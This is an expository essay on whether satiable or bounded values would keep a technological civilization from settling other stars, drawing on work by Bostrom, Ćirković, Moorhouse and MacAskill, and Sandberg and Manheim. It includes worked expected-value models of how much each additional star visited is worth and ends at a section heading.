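# Bounded Goals of Universal Scope: Values That Can Be Satisfied but Apply Everywhere

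## Why satiable values seem to keep a civilization at home

A goal is satiable when it is possible to have enough. Hunger is satiable because after a certain number of meals, more food does nothing for it. A collector who wants as many stamps as possible has an insatiable goal, because one more stamp would always improve the collection. A technically mature civilization could probably send machines to other stars, and from there to other galaxies. Whether it would do so depends on what it wants, and it seems that a civilization with satiable wants would not.

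The question of whether satiable values keep a civilization at home comes up in writing about the distant future of humanity and the machines it may build, and in writing about the Fermi paradox. The paradox is that the Galaxy is old enough for some civilization to have crossed it long ago, yet astronomers have found no sign that any did. If satiable values do keep civilizations at home, that would partly explain the paradox and give a rough guide to which futures involve no expansion to other stars.

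### Goals, value and expected value

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. Most people, for example, want a train ticket only because they want to get somewhere. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to bring about outcomes, such as a person, a machine or, with some idealization, a whole civilization.

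In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a paper on artificial agents, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on a single island. So an outsider can infer little from a civilization's intelligence about whether its goals are modest. Bostrom also argued that some instrumental goals serve almost every final goal. Acquiring resources is one of them, since an agent with good enough technology can turn matter and energy into nearly anything. To predict whether a civilization will spread through space, we therefore need to know what it ultimately wants and how much spreading would help it get that.

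A value function puts the first piece into numbers by assigning a number to every possible state of the world, with higher numbers for states the agent prefers. To set the scale, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, give human extinction the value 0 and the best future that humanity could feasibly reach the value 1. Another future is then worth 0.5 if getting it for certain is as good as a coin toss between the best future and extinction. Anyone who would rather have a future for certain than take the coin toss values that future at more than 0.5. As they acknowledge, not every ethical outlook can be represented this way, because some outlooks provide no ranking for certain pairs of outcomes.

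An agent that does not know what its actions will lead to can compare them by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a civilization rates its present condition at 40. An expedition would raise that to 100 if it succeeded and lower it to 20 if it failed, because the effort would be wasted. With a 30 percent chance of success, the expected value of launching is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44, which is more than 40, so the civilization launches. With a 20 percent chance, the expected value is 36, so it stays home.

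### Where a civilization could go

Physics limits how far any expedition can get. Nothing travels faster than light, and the space between distant galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate. Gravity holds the galaxies of a small group together, but the expansion carries other groups away. The distance ahead of a ship bound for one of those groups therefore grows as it travels, and if the group is too far away, the ship will never reach it.

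Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, uses "affectable universe" to mean everything that light sent now could ever reach. Spacecraft would be slower than light, so the reachable universe, the part that something launched now could ever get to, is somewhat smaller. It is also much smaller than the region astronomers can see, and many of the galaxies in telescope images are already permanently out of reach. It shrinks every year as more galaxies pass beyond its edge, so anyone who intends to go has a reason to leave soon. Ord cautions that these limits follow from the standard cosmological model and might not hold if a model without accelerating expansion replaced it.

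Most writers on the subject imagine the vehicle as a self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe (after the mathematician John von Neumann), an automatic spacecraft that makes copies of itself. It reaches a star, collects raw material and builds an industrial base, which makes more probes and launches them towards other stars. As Bostrom points out, the sender pays only for the first probe that works. Nobody has built such a machine, but if it is feasible, expense is not much of a reason to stay at home, and a civilization that stays must lack a motive to leave.

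### The simple argument

Satiable values look like just the thing to remove the motive. The argument runs:

1. A civilization that can soon satisfy its wants needs few resources.
2. Resources are the reason to spread.
3. So a civilization that can soon satisfy its wants stays at home.

The first step of the simple argument is that a civilization can satisfy many wants early in its growth. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) support this step in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, where they observe that after enough economic growth, a small fraction of income could achieve nearly all there is to gain under many ordinary values. They imagine a world that spends 5 percent of its output on giving every person a basic income of $40,000 a year. At the population of 2018, that world would need an economy 50 to 75 times larger than the actual one. This is about six doublings, which would be enormous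 by the standards of economic history but far less than a single star could support. They are concerned with how to share such wealth, and they do not infer that its owners would ignore the rest of space.

The closest published argument to the second step is in an essay by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, *Against the Empire* (2008). The essay contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads from star to star and takes in ever more resources, with a "city-state", which stays compact, perhaps drawing on a few neighbouring systems, and works on using what it has more efficiently. Ćirković expects the city-state to be the usual outcome, because better technology gets more from the same material and so removes the economic need for an empire. He argues that expansion beyond a certain size even does harm, because signals take too long to cross the territory. The death of the home star doesn't force a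 civilization to move soon either. Stars convert less than 1 percent of their mass into usable energy, and he estimates that the gravitational field of a burnt-out stellar remnant holds at least ten times more energy than fusion releases.

An older version comes from Newman and Sagan (1978), in *Galactic Civilizations*. They borrow a calculation to show that settling space cannot relieve population pressure for long. If humanity kept growing by 2 percent a year and settled new planets at the speed of light, then after 500 years every habitable world within about 160 light years would be as crowded as Earth, and growth would have to slow anyway. Any society that lasts must therefore learn to limit its numbers. They also speculate that in a society that has abolished ageing, individuals would have more to lose from a dangerous voyage, and the society might develop "a profound commitment to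 stasis".

Neither work states the simple argument outright. Ćirković reasons mainly from efficiency and from the fading of biological drives once minds no longer run on biology. This leaves open which motives would replace the old ones, and on Bostrom's first claim almost any could. The simple argument settles the question by assuming from the start that the civilization's wants are modest.

The stipulation also protects this argument from a standard objection. Newman and Sagan quote Michael Hart, who held that a loss of motivation could explain the absence of visitors on Earth only if it affected every civilization in the Galaxy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) likewise argues that advanced civilizations need not share values, and that a small minority that sends out probes could seed a large region over millions of years. *The Grabby Values Selection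 Thesis* adds that values differ in how strongly they favour settling space, and that those which favour it more will spread more. These points count against satiable values as a complete solution to the Fermi paradox, but not against the claim that any given civilization with satiable values would stay at home.

### Three imagined civilizations

We can test that claim on three imaginary civilizations whose values are plain. They have the same technology, including self-replicating probes, and each starts from a single planetary system. Unlike real civilizations, they have no factions and never change their minds, so any difference in their behaviour comes from what they want.

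The contented civilization wants good lives for its own members. It would be satisfied with the future that Moorhouse and MacAskill call "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people are alive at any one time, all are happy and free to do nearly anything that does not harm others, and war and environmental destruction have ended. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this is close to the best that humanity could do, but the contented civilization does not. Once its members live like that, its value function has almost levelled off and a second star would add next to nothing, so the simple argument holds in this case.

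Bostrom argues that even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the resources of other stars to build stronger defences for the planet, or computers that work out better ways of running it. The gains might be tiny, but after the first probe, so would the effort. He extends the argument to an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could keep acquiring resources to recount them, as long as it had nothing better to do and recounting sacrificed nothing that mattered to it. The argument depends on those conditions, and expansion might not meet them. Bostrom himself lists reasons for a powerful agent to forgo a technology, including the fear that it might upset the agent's own stability, and machines that copy themselves beyond anyone's supervision seem to pose that risk. A contented civilization that gives even modest weight to that risk, and does not care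 about a tiny gain in security, has no reason to launch.

The maximizing civilization wants as much of some good as possible, such as happy lives or, in Bostrom's stock example, paperclips. Each star it uses adds about as much value as the one before, so its wants are never met, and the simple argument, which covers only satiable wants, does not apply to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view of this shape linear, and on such a view nearly all accessible resources must be put to good use before the future is even half as good as it could be. They offer a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. The contented civilization takes the guaranteed utopia, but the maximizing civilization gambles, because one planetary system holds far less than a hundred-thousandth of the resources within reach.

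The compassionate civilization wants there to be no suffering anywhere. Its value function is the negative of the total amount of suffering, so the highest possible value is zero, and no amount of matter or energy can raise it further. Like the contented civilization's goal, this goal can be fully achieved, so the simple argument ought to apply.

Suppose the compassionate civilization begins with 10 units of suffering at home, and there is a one in ten chance that a planet around another star holds creatures with 100 units between them. The expected total is 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20. If the civilization permanently ends all suffering at home, the expected total falls to 10, all of it on that planet. More comfort at home would not reduce this remainder, and more energy would help only if the civilization used it to reach the other star, which may take very little. Its reason to go is the possible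 suffering there, and it would have the same reason even if the planet had no useful resources.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a similar but milder outlook, in which the value of good things levels off, and good and bad things are scored separately before the two scores are added. Once the value of good things has levelled off, more of them cannot make up for the bad ones, so a good future must contain almost nothing bad. Their calculation concerns what humanity's own descendants do, so it does not by itself give anyone a reason to inspect other civilizations' planets. But it shows that a value function can have an upper limit and still be very hard to satisfy.

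The compassionate civilization could stay at home like the contented one if it knew that the rest of the reachable universe was lifeless and would stay so, but it is not obvious how it could know this without looking. It might also refuse to found colonies. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, from some suffering-focused perspectives, widespread settlement of other stars would be a moral catastrophe, presumably because settlers take the capacity to suffer with them. But refusing to settle a planet does nothing for creatures already suffering there, and a civilization can send probes without sending settlers. Ćirković expects even his home-loving city-states to keep a careful watch on the Galaxy with telescopes and tiny probes, much as Greek cities kept scouts and agents beyond their borders.

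The contented civilization and the compassionate one both want something that has a best possible state, but only the contented one can reach it without leaving home. Something other than the existence of a maximum must therefore determine how far a civilization has to go.

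## Limits on value and limits on space

We can see what separates the contented civilization from the compassionate one by splitting a value function into two parts, one for how much value there can be and one for where it comes from.

### The curve and the region

Suppose an agent scores the world in two steps. It adds up everything relevant that happens inside some region D, and then it converts the total, S, into a value by means of a function f:

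V = f(S), where S is the sum, over every place and moment in D, of what happens there.

"What happens there" is the amount of whatever the agent cares about, such as happy years, paperclips or broken promises. The region D is the goal's scope, the part of space and time whose contents count towards it. The function f gives the value of the total, S. For a collector who wants ten thousand stamps in her album, D is the album, and f rises until S reaches 10,000 and then stays flat. Some goals about how things compare with one another don't fit this form. For example, an agent that wants everybody to be equally rich cannot work out its score by adding up places one at a time. But most of the goals discussed in writing about space settlement fit it, at least roughly.

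A value function is bounded above when there is some number that it cannot exceed in any possible state of the world. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the word in the same way, and on their definition the limit has to hold "even in theory", so a mere shortage of matter does not make a goal bounded. A goal has limited scope when D leaves out part of the universe. Either limit can occur without the other, which gives four combinations:

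| | Limited scope | Universal scope |
|---|---|---|
| **Bounded above** | A hundred billion people live well in the home system | Nobody suffers anywhere, or at least a million paperclips exist somewhere |
| **Unbounded** | As many happy years as possible on the home planet | As many paperclips as possible, anywhere |

The simple argument for staying at home starts from the top row of this table, but its conclusion holds only for values in the left-hand column, and not for all of those. For example, an agent that wants as many happy years as possible on one planet can never have enough of them, so it may well bring in energy and raw materials from other stars once it has used up the planet's own.

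### Cheap satisfaction and reach

A civilization's behaviour also depends on how many resources its goal requires and where the work has to be done. The formula includes neither, because both depend on the world as well as the goal.

A goal's saturation point is the state beyond which more resources add almost no value. A goal is resource-satiable if a small share of the available resources is enough to reach that point. A bounded goal need not be resource-satiable. Suppose an agent wants a garden at every star, and its value function is the fraction of stars that have one. That function can never exceed 1, but each new garden adds the same amount of value until every star has one.

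An unbounded goal can come close to being satiable. A reader of the research organisation Forethought's newsletter asked why anybody should prefer a value function with a hard ceiling to a logarithm, which keeps flattening but never stops rising. If value is the base-10 logarithm of the number of stars a civilization uses, one star is worth 0, ten are worth 1 and a hundred are worth 2. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the affectable universe at about 10²² stars in 20 billion galaxies, so using them all would be worth 22. Using 1 percent of them would be worth 20, or 91 percent of the maximum. But 1 percent of the stars is still about 200 million galaxies' worth, so a civilization can be satisfied with a small share of what it could have and still expand on an enormous scale.

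Reach is the region in which an agent must act or observe to achieve its goal. An agent's scope depends on what it wants, while its reach depends on where the means, obstacles and evidence are. If an agent wants a million paperclips to exist somewhere, its scope is the whole universe, but its reach is a single factory. If an agent wants only to keep its home planet safe, its scope is that planet, but its reach extends to wherever a danger might start.

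Scope and reach both differ from what an agent can physically get to. A goal with universal scope applies to events beyond the reachable universe, so no agent can fully achieve it if it requires action there.

### "Some" and "all"

The two goals in the top right-hand cell of the table call for very different behaviour. "At least a million paperclips exist somewhere" is an at-least goal, which requires only that some places in D together hold enough of the thing. "Nobody suffers anywhere" is a none-anywhere goal, which requires the thing to be absent from every place in D, so a single instance anywhere defeats or diminishes it.

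Enlarging D therefore makes it easier to satisfy a goal that something exist somewhere in D, and harder to satisfy a goal that it exist nowhere in D. Suppose each of 1,000 planets has an independent 1 percent chance of containing a certain crystal. An agent that wants the crystal to exist somewhere will almost certainly have its goal satisfied without doing anything. For an agent that wants it to exist nowhere, the chance is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Finding one crystal is enough to show that the first agent has succeeded and the second has failed, but confirming that there are no crystals requires ruling out every planet. The next section covers how to calculate the value of checking one more planet.

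A goal that names a small number can still apply everywhere, because it can look like an at-least goal but include a none-anywhere goal. Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips has a modest goal if "exactly 32" refers to a box on its desk. If it refers to the universe, the agent wants at least 32 paperclips, which is easy to achieve, and also wants there to be no thirty-third paperclip anywhere.

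None-anywhere goals can be strict or graded. A strict version assigns 1 to a universe without suffering and 0 to every other universe. If one creature suffered long ago, or suffers now beyond the edge of the reachable universe, an agent with this goal has already failed and has no reason to help anyone. The agent can avoid this problem by redrawing D to include only the future of the reachable universe, but it would still lose all motivation after a single failure there. The graded version, which the compassionate civilization uses, assigns minus the total amount of suffering, so helping some creatures remains just as worthwhile when others can't be helped. It is therefore the better guide to what a determined opponent of suffering would do.

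### A ceiling on the value of the whole universe

Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay contains the most systematic published treatment of bounded value functions at this scale, although its subject is not expansion. They ask how easily humanity could reach a "mostly-great" future, meaning one worth more than half as much as the best it could feasibly achieve. They call a moral view "easygoing" if it would count a wide range of likely futures as mostly-great, and "fussy" if it would count only a narrow range. They argue that most bounded views are fussy, even though such views might seem easygoing because it might be possible to get most of the value with a fraction of the resources.

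They think the most natural kind of bounded view limits the value of the universe as a whole. On leading cosmological theories, the universe is far bigger than the part astronomers can observe, and it may be infinite. If so, it very likely contains a vast number of other civilizations whose lives also count, and humanity can change the total value by only a tiny proportion. A smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so within the range humanity can affect, value rises almost in proportion to the resources humanity uses well. The view therefore has the same practical implications as a linear one, on which even an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of what was possible.

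For example, let the value of S units of good be f(S) = S / (S + 10), which climbs towards 1 and is halfway there when S is 10. Suppose a civilization can produce at most 10 units of good. If it is alone in the universe, the first 5 units raise the value from 0 to 0.33, and all 10 raise it to 0.5. Half the resources achieve two thirds of the gain, so there is some temptation to stop early. If other civilizations have already produced 1,000 units, half the resources achieve only 50.2 percent of the gain, so that temptation disappears. The full gain is now only about 0.0001, but this doesn't change which action is best, because the gains from all the available actions have shrunk together.

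This argument requires a civilization's contribution to be small compared with the distance over which the curve bends, not only compared with the total. If each additional unit of good halves the remaining gap to the ceiling, the first 5 units a civilization adds secure 97 percent of the gain that 10 would bring, whether the rest of the universe holds nothing or 1,000 units. A civilization with these values would be just as ready to stop early in a crowded universe as in an empty one. The argument also doesn't cover curves with a corner, such as one that goes flat at a million paperclips. If aliens have already made a million, another paperclip adds no value. So a ceiling on the value of the whole universe produces nearly linear behaviour for curves that bend gradually, which may well be the most plausible ones, but not for every bounded function.

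A recent proposal in population ethics has a ceiling of this kind. *The Saturation View* (MacAskill 2026) presents a theory, developed with Christian Tarsney, on which variety matters and another life adds less value the more lives like it already exist. According to Forethought's summary, total achievable value has an upper limit because there are only so many kinds of experience, and the value of a world is finite and well defined even if the universe is infinite. Readers of Forethought's newsletter objected that the value of helping somebody here would then depend on what happens in distant galaxies. One of them added that in an infinite universe every kind of experience would already have occurred infinitely often, so nothing anyone did would matter. The objection about distant galaxies applies to any curved f with universal scope. The objection that nothing would matter is more serious,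 but it holds only if the curve has become completely flat. As long as any slope remains, an agent that cares about nothing else has as much reason to act as before.

### A ceiling on the difference one civilization makes

To be easygoing, a view must therefore put its ceiling somewhere else. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider views that count only the difference humanity makes, V = f(S with humanity − S without humanity). They compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. On a difference-making view, only what people do inside their own bubble counts, however many other bubbles the ocean contains. The ceiling must also be low. If even all the accessible galaxies would bring humanity only a small part of the way to it, the curve would again be almost straight over the relevant range.

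Such a view takes little to satisfy, but it conflicts with a principle called stochastic dominance. Under this principle, one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of total value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. A difference-making view can violate this principle. Suppose the rest of the universe contains either 0 or 10 units of good, with equal probability, and a civilization must choose between two plans. Plan A adds 10 units in either case. Plan B adds 21 units if the rest contains 0, and 1 unit if it contains 10.

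| Good in the rest of the universe | Total under plan A | Total under plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 21 |
| 10 | 20 | 11 |

Plan A gives an even chance of a total of 10 or 20, and plan B gives an even chance of 11 or 21. Anyone who cares how good the universe turns out to be should choose B. But suppose the civilization values only the difference it makes, up to a ceiling of 10 units. Plan A scores 10 for certain. Plan B scores either 10 (it adds 21 units, but 11 are above the ceiling) or 1, for an average of 5.5. The civilization therefore chooses A, accepting worse prospects for the universe to make its own contribution more reliable.

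That is a strong objection to difference-making as an account of what is truly valuable, which is what Moorhouse and MacAskill are looking for, but a weaker one to difference-making as a description of what some civilization might want. Many people would rather be sure of having done some good themselves than improve the world's overall prospects, and a whole civilization could have the same preference.

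### Goods and bads, separately or together

So far S has been a total of good things. When there are also bad things, the curve can be applied in two ways, and Moorhouse and MacAskill show that the choice has large effects. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the curve to the result, so V = f(g − b). Separate aggregation, the two-score method from the previous section, applies the curve to the goods and the bads separately and adds the results, so V = f(g) + f(−b). They assume that f flattens out as goods accumulate and equals zero when there is nothing good or bad.

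Their example compares a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to a future with 5 units of good and none of bad. For a definite result, let f(x) = x / (x + 1) for goods, with a mirror image of the same curve for bads:

| Method | 10 goods and 1 bad | 5 goods and no bads |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | f(9) = 0.90 | f(5) = 0.83 |
| Separate | f(10) + f(−1) = 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 | f(5) = 0.83 |

Joint aggregation favours the bigger, slightly flawed future, but separate aggregation favours the smaller, flawless one. Under separate aggregation, the tenth unit of good adds little value, while the first unit of bad subtracts more because bads have their own curve, which is steep at the start.

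At the scale of the universe, the effect is extreme. Suppose one planetary system in the state of common-sense utopia is enough to get halfway to the ceiling on goods, and the curve treats bads symmetrically. Then one planetary system full of bads is enough to get halfway to the lowest possible score for bads. A civilization that occupies all 10²² stars and makes everything perfect except at one, which is full of bads, scores about 1 for its goods and at best −0.5 for its bads, so it misses the threshold for a mostly-great future because of a flaw in one part in 10²². The same fraction of the world's present wealth, estimated at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

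Assuming symmetric limits on goods and bads is lenient, because many people think that the worst possible world is much worse than the best possible world is good. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) personally estimates that bads such as suffering should count about four to ten times as much as goods such as happiness. There may also be no lower limit on value at all. With a lower limit, an agent that aggregated goods and bads separately, in a world already near that limit, could add any quantity of further bads with almost no loss of value, and would do so to gain a small amount of good. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this plainly wrong. Without a lower limit, an even smaller flaw is enough to spoil a perfect future. Raising the upper limit on goods would make the view more tolerant of flaws, but a high limit makes the view nearly linear, and it is then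 hard to satisfy because of the resources it requires.

Joint aggregation avoids this intolerance but has its own problems. If N goods balance one bad, a future with a million galaxies of bads and N million galaxies of goods has a value of zero, the same as extinction. If one common-sense utopia around one star were added, that future would count as mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this "scale tipping", and they find it hard to believe that such a small change could make such a large difference. A jointly aggregating view with no lower limit may also favour human extinction, because a very small chance of an extremely bad future can outweigh a large chance of a near-best one. It might not if aliens would otherwise settle the same region and create a worse future there than humans would.

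The only remaining easygoing view is bounded on the difference humanity makes, has a low ceiling, and adds goods and bads jointly. Moorhouse and MacAskill regard this as a narrow and rather implausible slice of the possibilities. Their result weakens the simple argument, but more for some views than for others. A view with a ceiling on the value of the whole universe gives a civilization a reason to gather nearly everything within reach, if its curve bends gradually. A view that has a low ceiling and adds goods and bads separately gives it hardly any reason to gather more, and quite a strong reason not to found colonies where something might go wrong. Whether such a civilization should also deal with distant bads that it did not create depends on D, the region whose contents it counts. The essay's definition of a difference-making view leaves that fairly open, since rescuing a distant creature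 also makes a difference.

### A maximum without a levelling-off

The compassionate civilization's value function, V = −S, is a straight line, unlike the usual picture of a bounded goal as a curve that climbs steeply and then flattens. It has a maximum only because suffering, S, cannot fall below zero. Each unit of suffering counts the same, so ending the last unit in the universe is worth as much as ending the first of a billion. The contented civilization, by contrast, values further improvements less and less as it approaches its best state.

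This function is close to one end of the range that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe. They start from a view on which the value of goods has a ceiling but the disvalue of bads has no limit, then imagine lowering the ceiling. As it approaches zero, the view approaches strict negative utilitarianism, on which only reducing suffering matters.

The function also has no minimum. However dreadful a world is, doubling its size would seem to make it twice as bad. So the upper bound limits how good the universe can be, but not how much an agent may be able to improve it. If the universe contains a trillion units of suffering, for example, a trillion units of improvement are possible. A bounded goal can therefore have stakes as large as those of an unbounded one, depending on what the universe contains.

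### Unbounded goals in a finite universe

The agent in the opposite corner of the table wants as many paperclips as possible. Even this agent has a best state that it could bring about. In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that, if present physics is broadly right, any decision can bring about only a finite amount of value. The observable universe has a radius of about 46.5 billion light years, but nobody can still affect anything more than about 14.5 billion light years away. A region with finite space and mass can be in only finitely many distinguishable states. Sandberg and Manheim put the storage capacity of the reachable universe at roughly 10¹²² bits at most. Among finitely many states, one must be the best or several must tie for best, and the best can be only a finite number of steps better than the worst.

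A goal is "bounded above" if its value has an upper limit across all possible worlds, including worlds larger than ours. If the term only meant "has a best achievable state", every goal would be bounded and the bottom row of the table would be empty. The paperclip agent's function is unbounded because a larger universe would allow a higher score. The function does have a maximum in the actual universe, but the agent reaches it by turning all accessible matter into paperclips, so this maximum does not stop the agent from expanding.

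Sandberg and Manheim also deal with people who say that one thing is infinitely more important than another. Suppose somebody prefers any amount of A, however small, to any amount of B, and any amount of B to any amount of C. In a universe with room for at most 9 units of each, ordinary numbers can represent these preferences exactly. Give each C a value of 1, each B a value of 10 and each A a value of 100. The total is then a three-digit number with the count of As in front, and no quantity of Bs and Cs can make up for one missing A. With room for M units of each, the values are 1, M + 1 and (M + 1)². (Their own formula has M² + 1 in the last place, which is slightly too small: with M at 9, one A would be worth 82 and nine Bs would be worth 90.)

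One of their examples is a negative utilitarian who holds that any world without suffering is infinitely better than any world with some. Because the set of achievable worlds is finite, a value function with only finite numbers can also represent that person's preferences. A goal can therefore stay in the top row of the table even if it rules out accepting any suffering in exchange for something else.

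Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that physics could be wrong in a way that allows for infinite value. They mention in passing that some utilitarians might respond by giving up on maximizing finite value and trying to maximize the probability of producing an infinite amount. These utilitarians would pursue the most promising method first and less promising ones later, so each additional star would probably help them less than the one before. A goal that looks the most insatiable could then behave somewhat like a satiable one, although it would still require the future to go in a very particular way.

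Sandberg and Manheim argue that regions nobody can influence are irrelevant to decisions, because the value of a decision lies only in its effects. This is correct if f is a straight line, since a fixed quantity of suffering or paperclips beyond the horizon adds the same amount to the score of every option, but it can be false if f is curved. In the example of the curve S / (S + 10), 1,000 units of good wholly out of reach were enough to remove almost all of a civilization's inclination to stop early. So things an agent cannot reach can still affect its choices if they fall within the scope of its goal.

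### Distant means and distant times

An agent can have a goal that concerns only its home and still need to act far away. It may want a complete star catalogue in its home library, which requires measurements from many places. Or it may want protection from dangers that begin elsewhere, such as a collapse of the vacuum that spreads at almost the speed of light. In these cases D is small and the reach is large. An observer who saw such a civilization's probes arrive at a distant star could not tell from the probes alone whether the civilization cared about that star, all stars or only itself.

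Scope includes time as well as space, so a goal can be limited in space but not in time. Consider a civilization that wants its home planet to be free of suffering forever. At any one moment, this takes no more resources than anything the contented civilization wants. But it is a none-anywhere goal with respect to time, since a single bad century a billion years from now would count against it. To keep the total risk of failure below 1 percent for ten billion years at a constant annual rate, the civilization would need an annual risk of about one in a trillion or less. That could justify precautions, some far from home, that would be absurd for a society that planned only a thousand years ahead.

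A long future also requires fuel. Suppose a small civilization is content with a fixed population but wants to last as long as possible. It needs very little energy in any given year, but each additional star's worth of fuel prolongs its life by roughly the same amount. It can therefore have all the energy it wants at each moment and still want more for the future. Ćirković points out that a civilization can get far more energy out of a star than the star would radiate by itself, but the extra energy only postpones the shortage. Sandberg and Manheim argue that even the most frugal civilization will end, because ordinary matter is likely to decay and the universe to run down until no structure capable of valuing anything remains. More fuel would still be useful until then.

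A deadline has the opposite effect. Suppose an agent wants there to be no suffering anywhere during the next thousand years and does not care what happens afterwards. Its goal covers all of space, but nothing it does now can affect a star more than a thousand light years away before the deadline. If it also wants to learn by then whether it has succeeded, it can deal only with stars within 500 light years.

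## What one more star is worth

The marginal value of a star is the expected value a civilization gains by extending its presence to one more star. If the civilization wants something to exist nowhere, this gain may stay constant, rise or fall as it reaches more stars, depending on how it scores the instances that remain.

### A model with identical stars

Suppose N stars are within reach, and each has the same small probability p of being a bad site, one with something the civilization objects to, such as suffering creatures or a hidden weapon. The stars are independent, so finding a bad site at one gives no information about the others. A visit permanently turns a bad site into a good one and does no harm itself. After n visits, any remaining bad sites are among the N − n unvisited stars.

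The model is only an illustration. Nobody knows p for any real kind of bad site, and the example below has 10,000 stars, a tiny fraction of a galaxy.

A visit changes something only if the star is bad, which has probability p. It then reduces the number of bad sites from k + 1 to k, where k is the number among the other unvisited stars. If b(k) is how bad it is for k bad sites to remain, then

expected gain from a visit = p × the average of b(k + 1) − b(k),

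where the average is over the possible values of k. The goals below differ only in b. In the example, N is 10,000 and p is 0.001, so the civilization expects ten bad sites at the start.

### Counting bad sites, or wanting none at all

The compassionate civilization measures badness by the number of bad sites, so b(k) = k. Having one fewer bad site always reduces badness by 1, so every visit, from first to last, reduces expected badness by exactly p. The expected number of bad sites, (N − n)p, therefore falls in a straight line from 10 to 0.

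With an all-or-nothing goal, b is 0 if no bad site remains and 1 otherwise. Success requires every unvisited star to be good, which has probability (1 − p)^(N − n). A visit matters only if its star is bad and all the other unvisited stars are good, so it raises the chance of success by p(1 − p)^(N − n − 1), which grows with coverage. The chance of success is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.000045, at the start. It is still only 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37, after 9,000 visits, and reaches 1 after 10,000. The last visit raises it about 22,000 times as much as the first, because all the other stars are already good by then.

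### Tolerating a few

A civilization might accept up to T bad sites. Then b is 0 for T or fewer bad sites and 1 for more. A visit makes a difference only if its star is bad and exactly T of the other unvisited stars are bad, so the gain is p times the probability that exactly T of those others are bad. As the civilization visits more stars, the gain rises until the expected number of remaining bad sites is about T, and then falls.

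Suppose T is 5. At the start, the civilization expects ten bad sites, and the chance that there are no more than five is about 7 percent. After 8,000 visits, it expects two, and the chance rises to a little over 98 percent. A civilization that accepts that level of confidence can leave the remaining fifth of the stars unvisited.

| Visits made | Expected bad sites left | Chance of none | Chance of at most five |
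|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.000045 | 0.067 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.62 |
| 8,000 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| 9,000 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The saving is as large as a fifth because the example is small. The civilization can leave about 2,000 stars unvisited, and this number depends on T and p but hardly at all on N. With 100 billion stars, roughly a galaxy's worth, a civilization that tolerates five bad sites can still skip only about 2,000, or one star in 50 million.

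A standard that tolerates a fixed proportion of bad sites is much easier to meet. If the civilization accepts two bad sites per thousand stars, T is 20 in the example, and the chance of meeting the standard is already 99.8 percent before any probe leaves. With more stars, the chance is even higher. So it matters a great deal whether "a few are acceptable" means a few in total or a few per thousand.

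### Bad sites that make each other worse

Badness can also grow faster than the number of bad sites. If hostile outposts can help one another, ten may be more than ten times as dangerous as one. Let b(k) = k², which counts 1 for each bad site plus 2 for each pair of bad sites. The gain from a visit is then p + 2(N − n − 1)p². In the example, returns diminish from 0.021 for the first visit to 0.001 for the last. They never fall below p, because even a lone bad site has a badness of 1.

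The expected gain from the next visit under each goal is:

| Visits already made | Counting | None at all | At most five | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.000000045 | 0.000038 | 0.021 |
| 5,000 | 0.001 | 0.0000067 | 0.00018 | 0.011 |
| 9,000 | 0.001 | 0.00037 | 0.0000030 | 0.003 |
| 9,999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |

All four goals have a best possible state, but only the tolerant one has a point where further visits stop helping. That point comes very late, when only five stars remain unvisited.

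### When visits have a cost

Now suppose each visit costs a fixed amount c, in the same units as b. The counting civilization visits every star if c is less than p and no star if c is more, so no value of c would make it stop halfway.

The all-or-nothing civilization also goes everywhere or nowhere, but for a different reason. Each visit gains more than the last, so if the programme is worth starting, it is worth finishing. The full programme gains almost exactly 1 and costs 10,000c, so it is worthwhile if c is below about 0.0001. The civilization must plan the programme as a whole. If each visit costs 0.00005, all the visits together cost 0.5 and are well worth making, but the first gains only a thousandth of what it costs, so a civilization that judged each visit separately would never begin.

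The value of another visit also depends on how many have already been made. At a cost of 0.0005 per visit, the programme is not worth starting. But if the civilization has already completed 9,000 visits, the remaining 1,000 would cost 0.5 and raise the chance of success by 0.63, so it should finish. The earlier visits have made the later ones more valuable, so this reasoning does not commit the sunk-cost fallacy.

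| Cost per visit | Counting | None at all | At most five | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | Visits all | Visits all | Stops after about 7,760 | Visits all |
| 0.0005 | Visits all | Visits none | Visits none | Visits all |
| 0.005 | Visits none | Visits none | Visits none | Stops after about 8,000 |

The tolerant civilization stops when the gain from visiting one more star falls to the cost of the visit. At a cost of 0.00005, it stops with about 2,240 stars unvisited and a 97 percent chance of success. If self-replicating probes lower the cost to one billionth, it skips only about 170 stars. Tolerance therefore leaves many stars unvisited only if the cost of a visit is fairly high or the tolerated number is large.

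### Stars that differ, and stars that are linked

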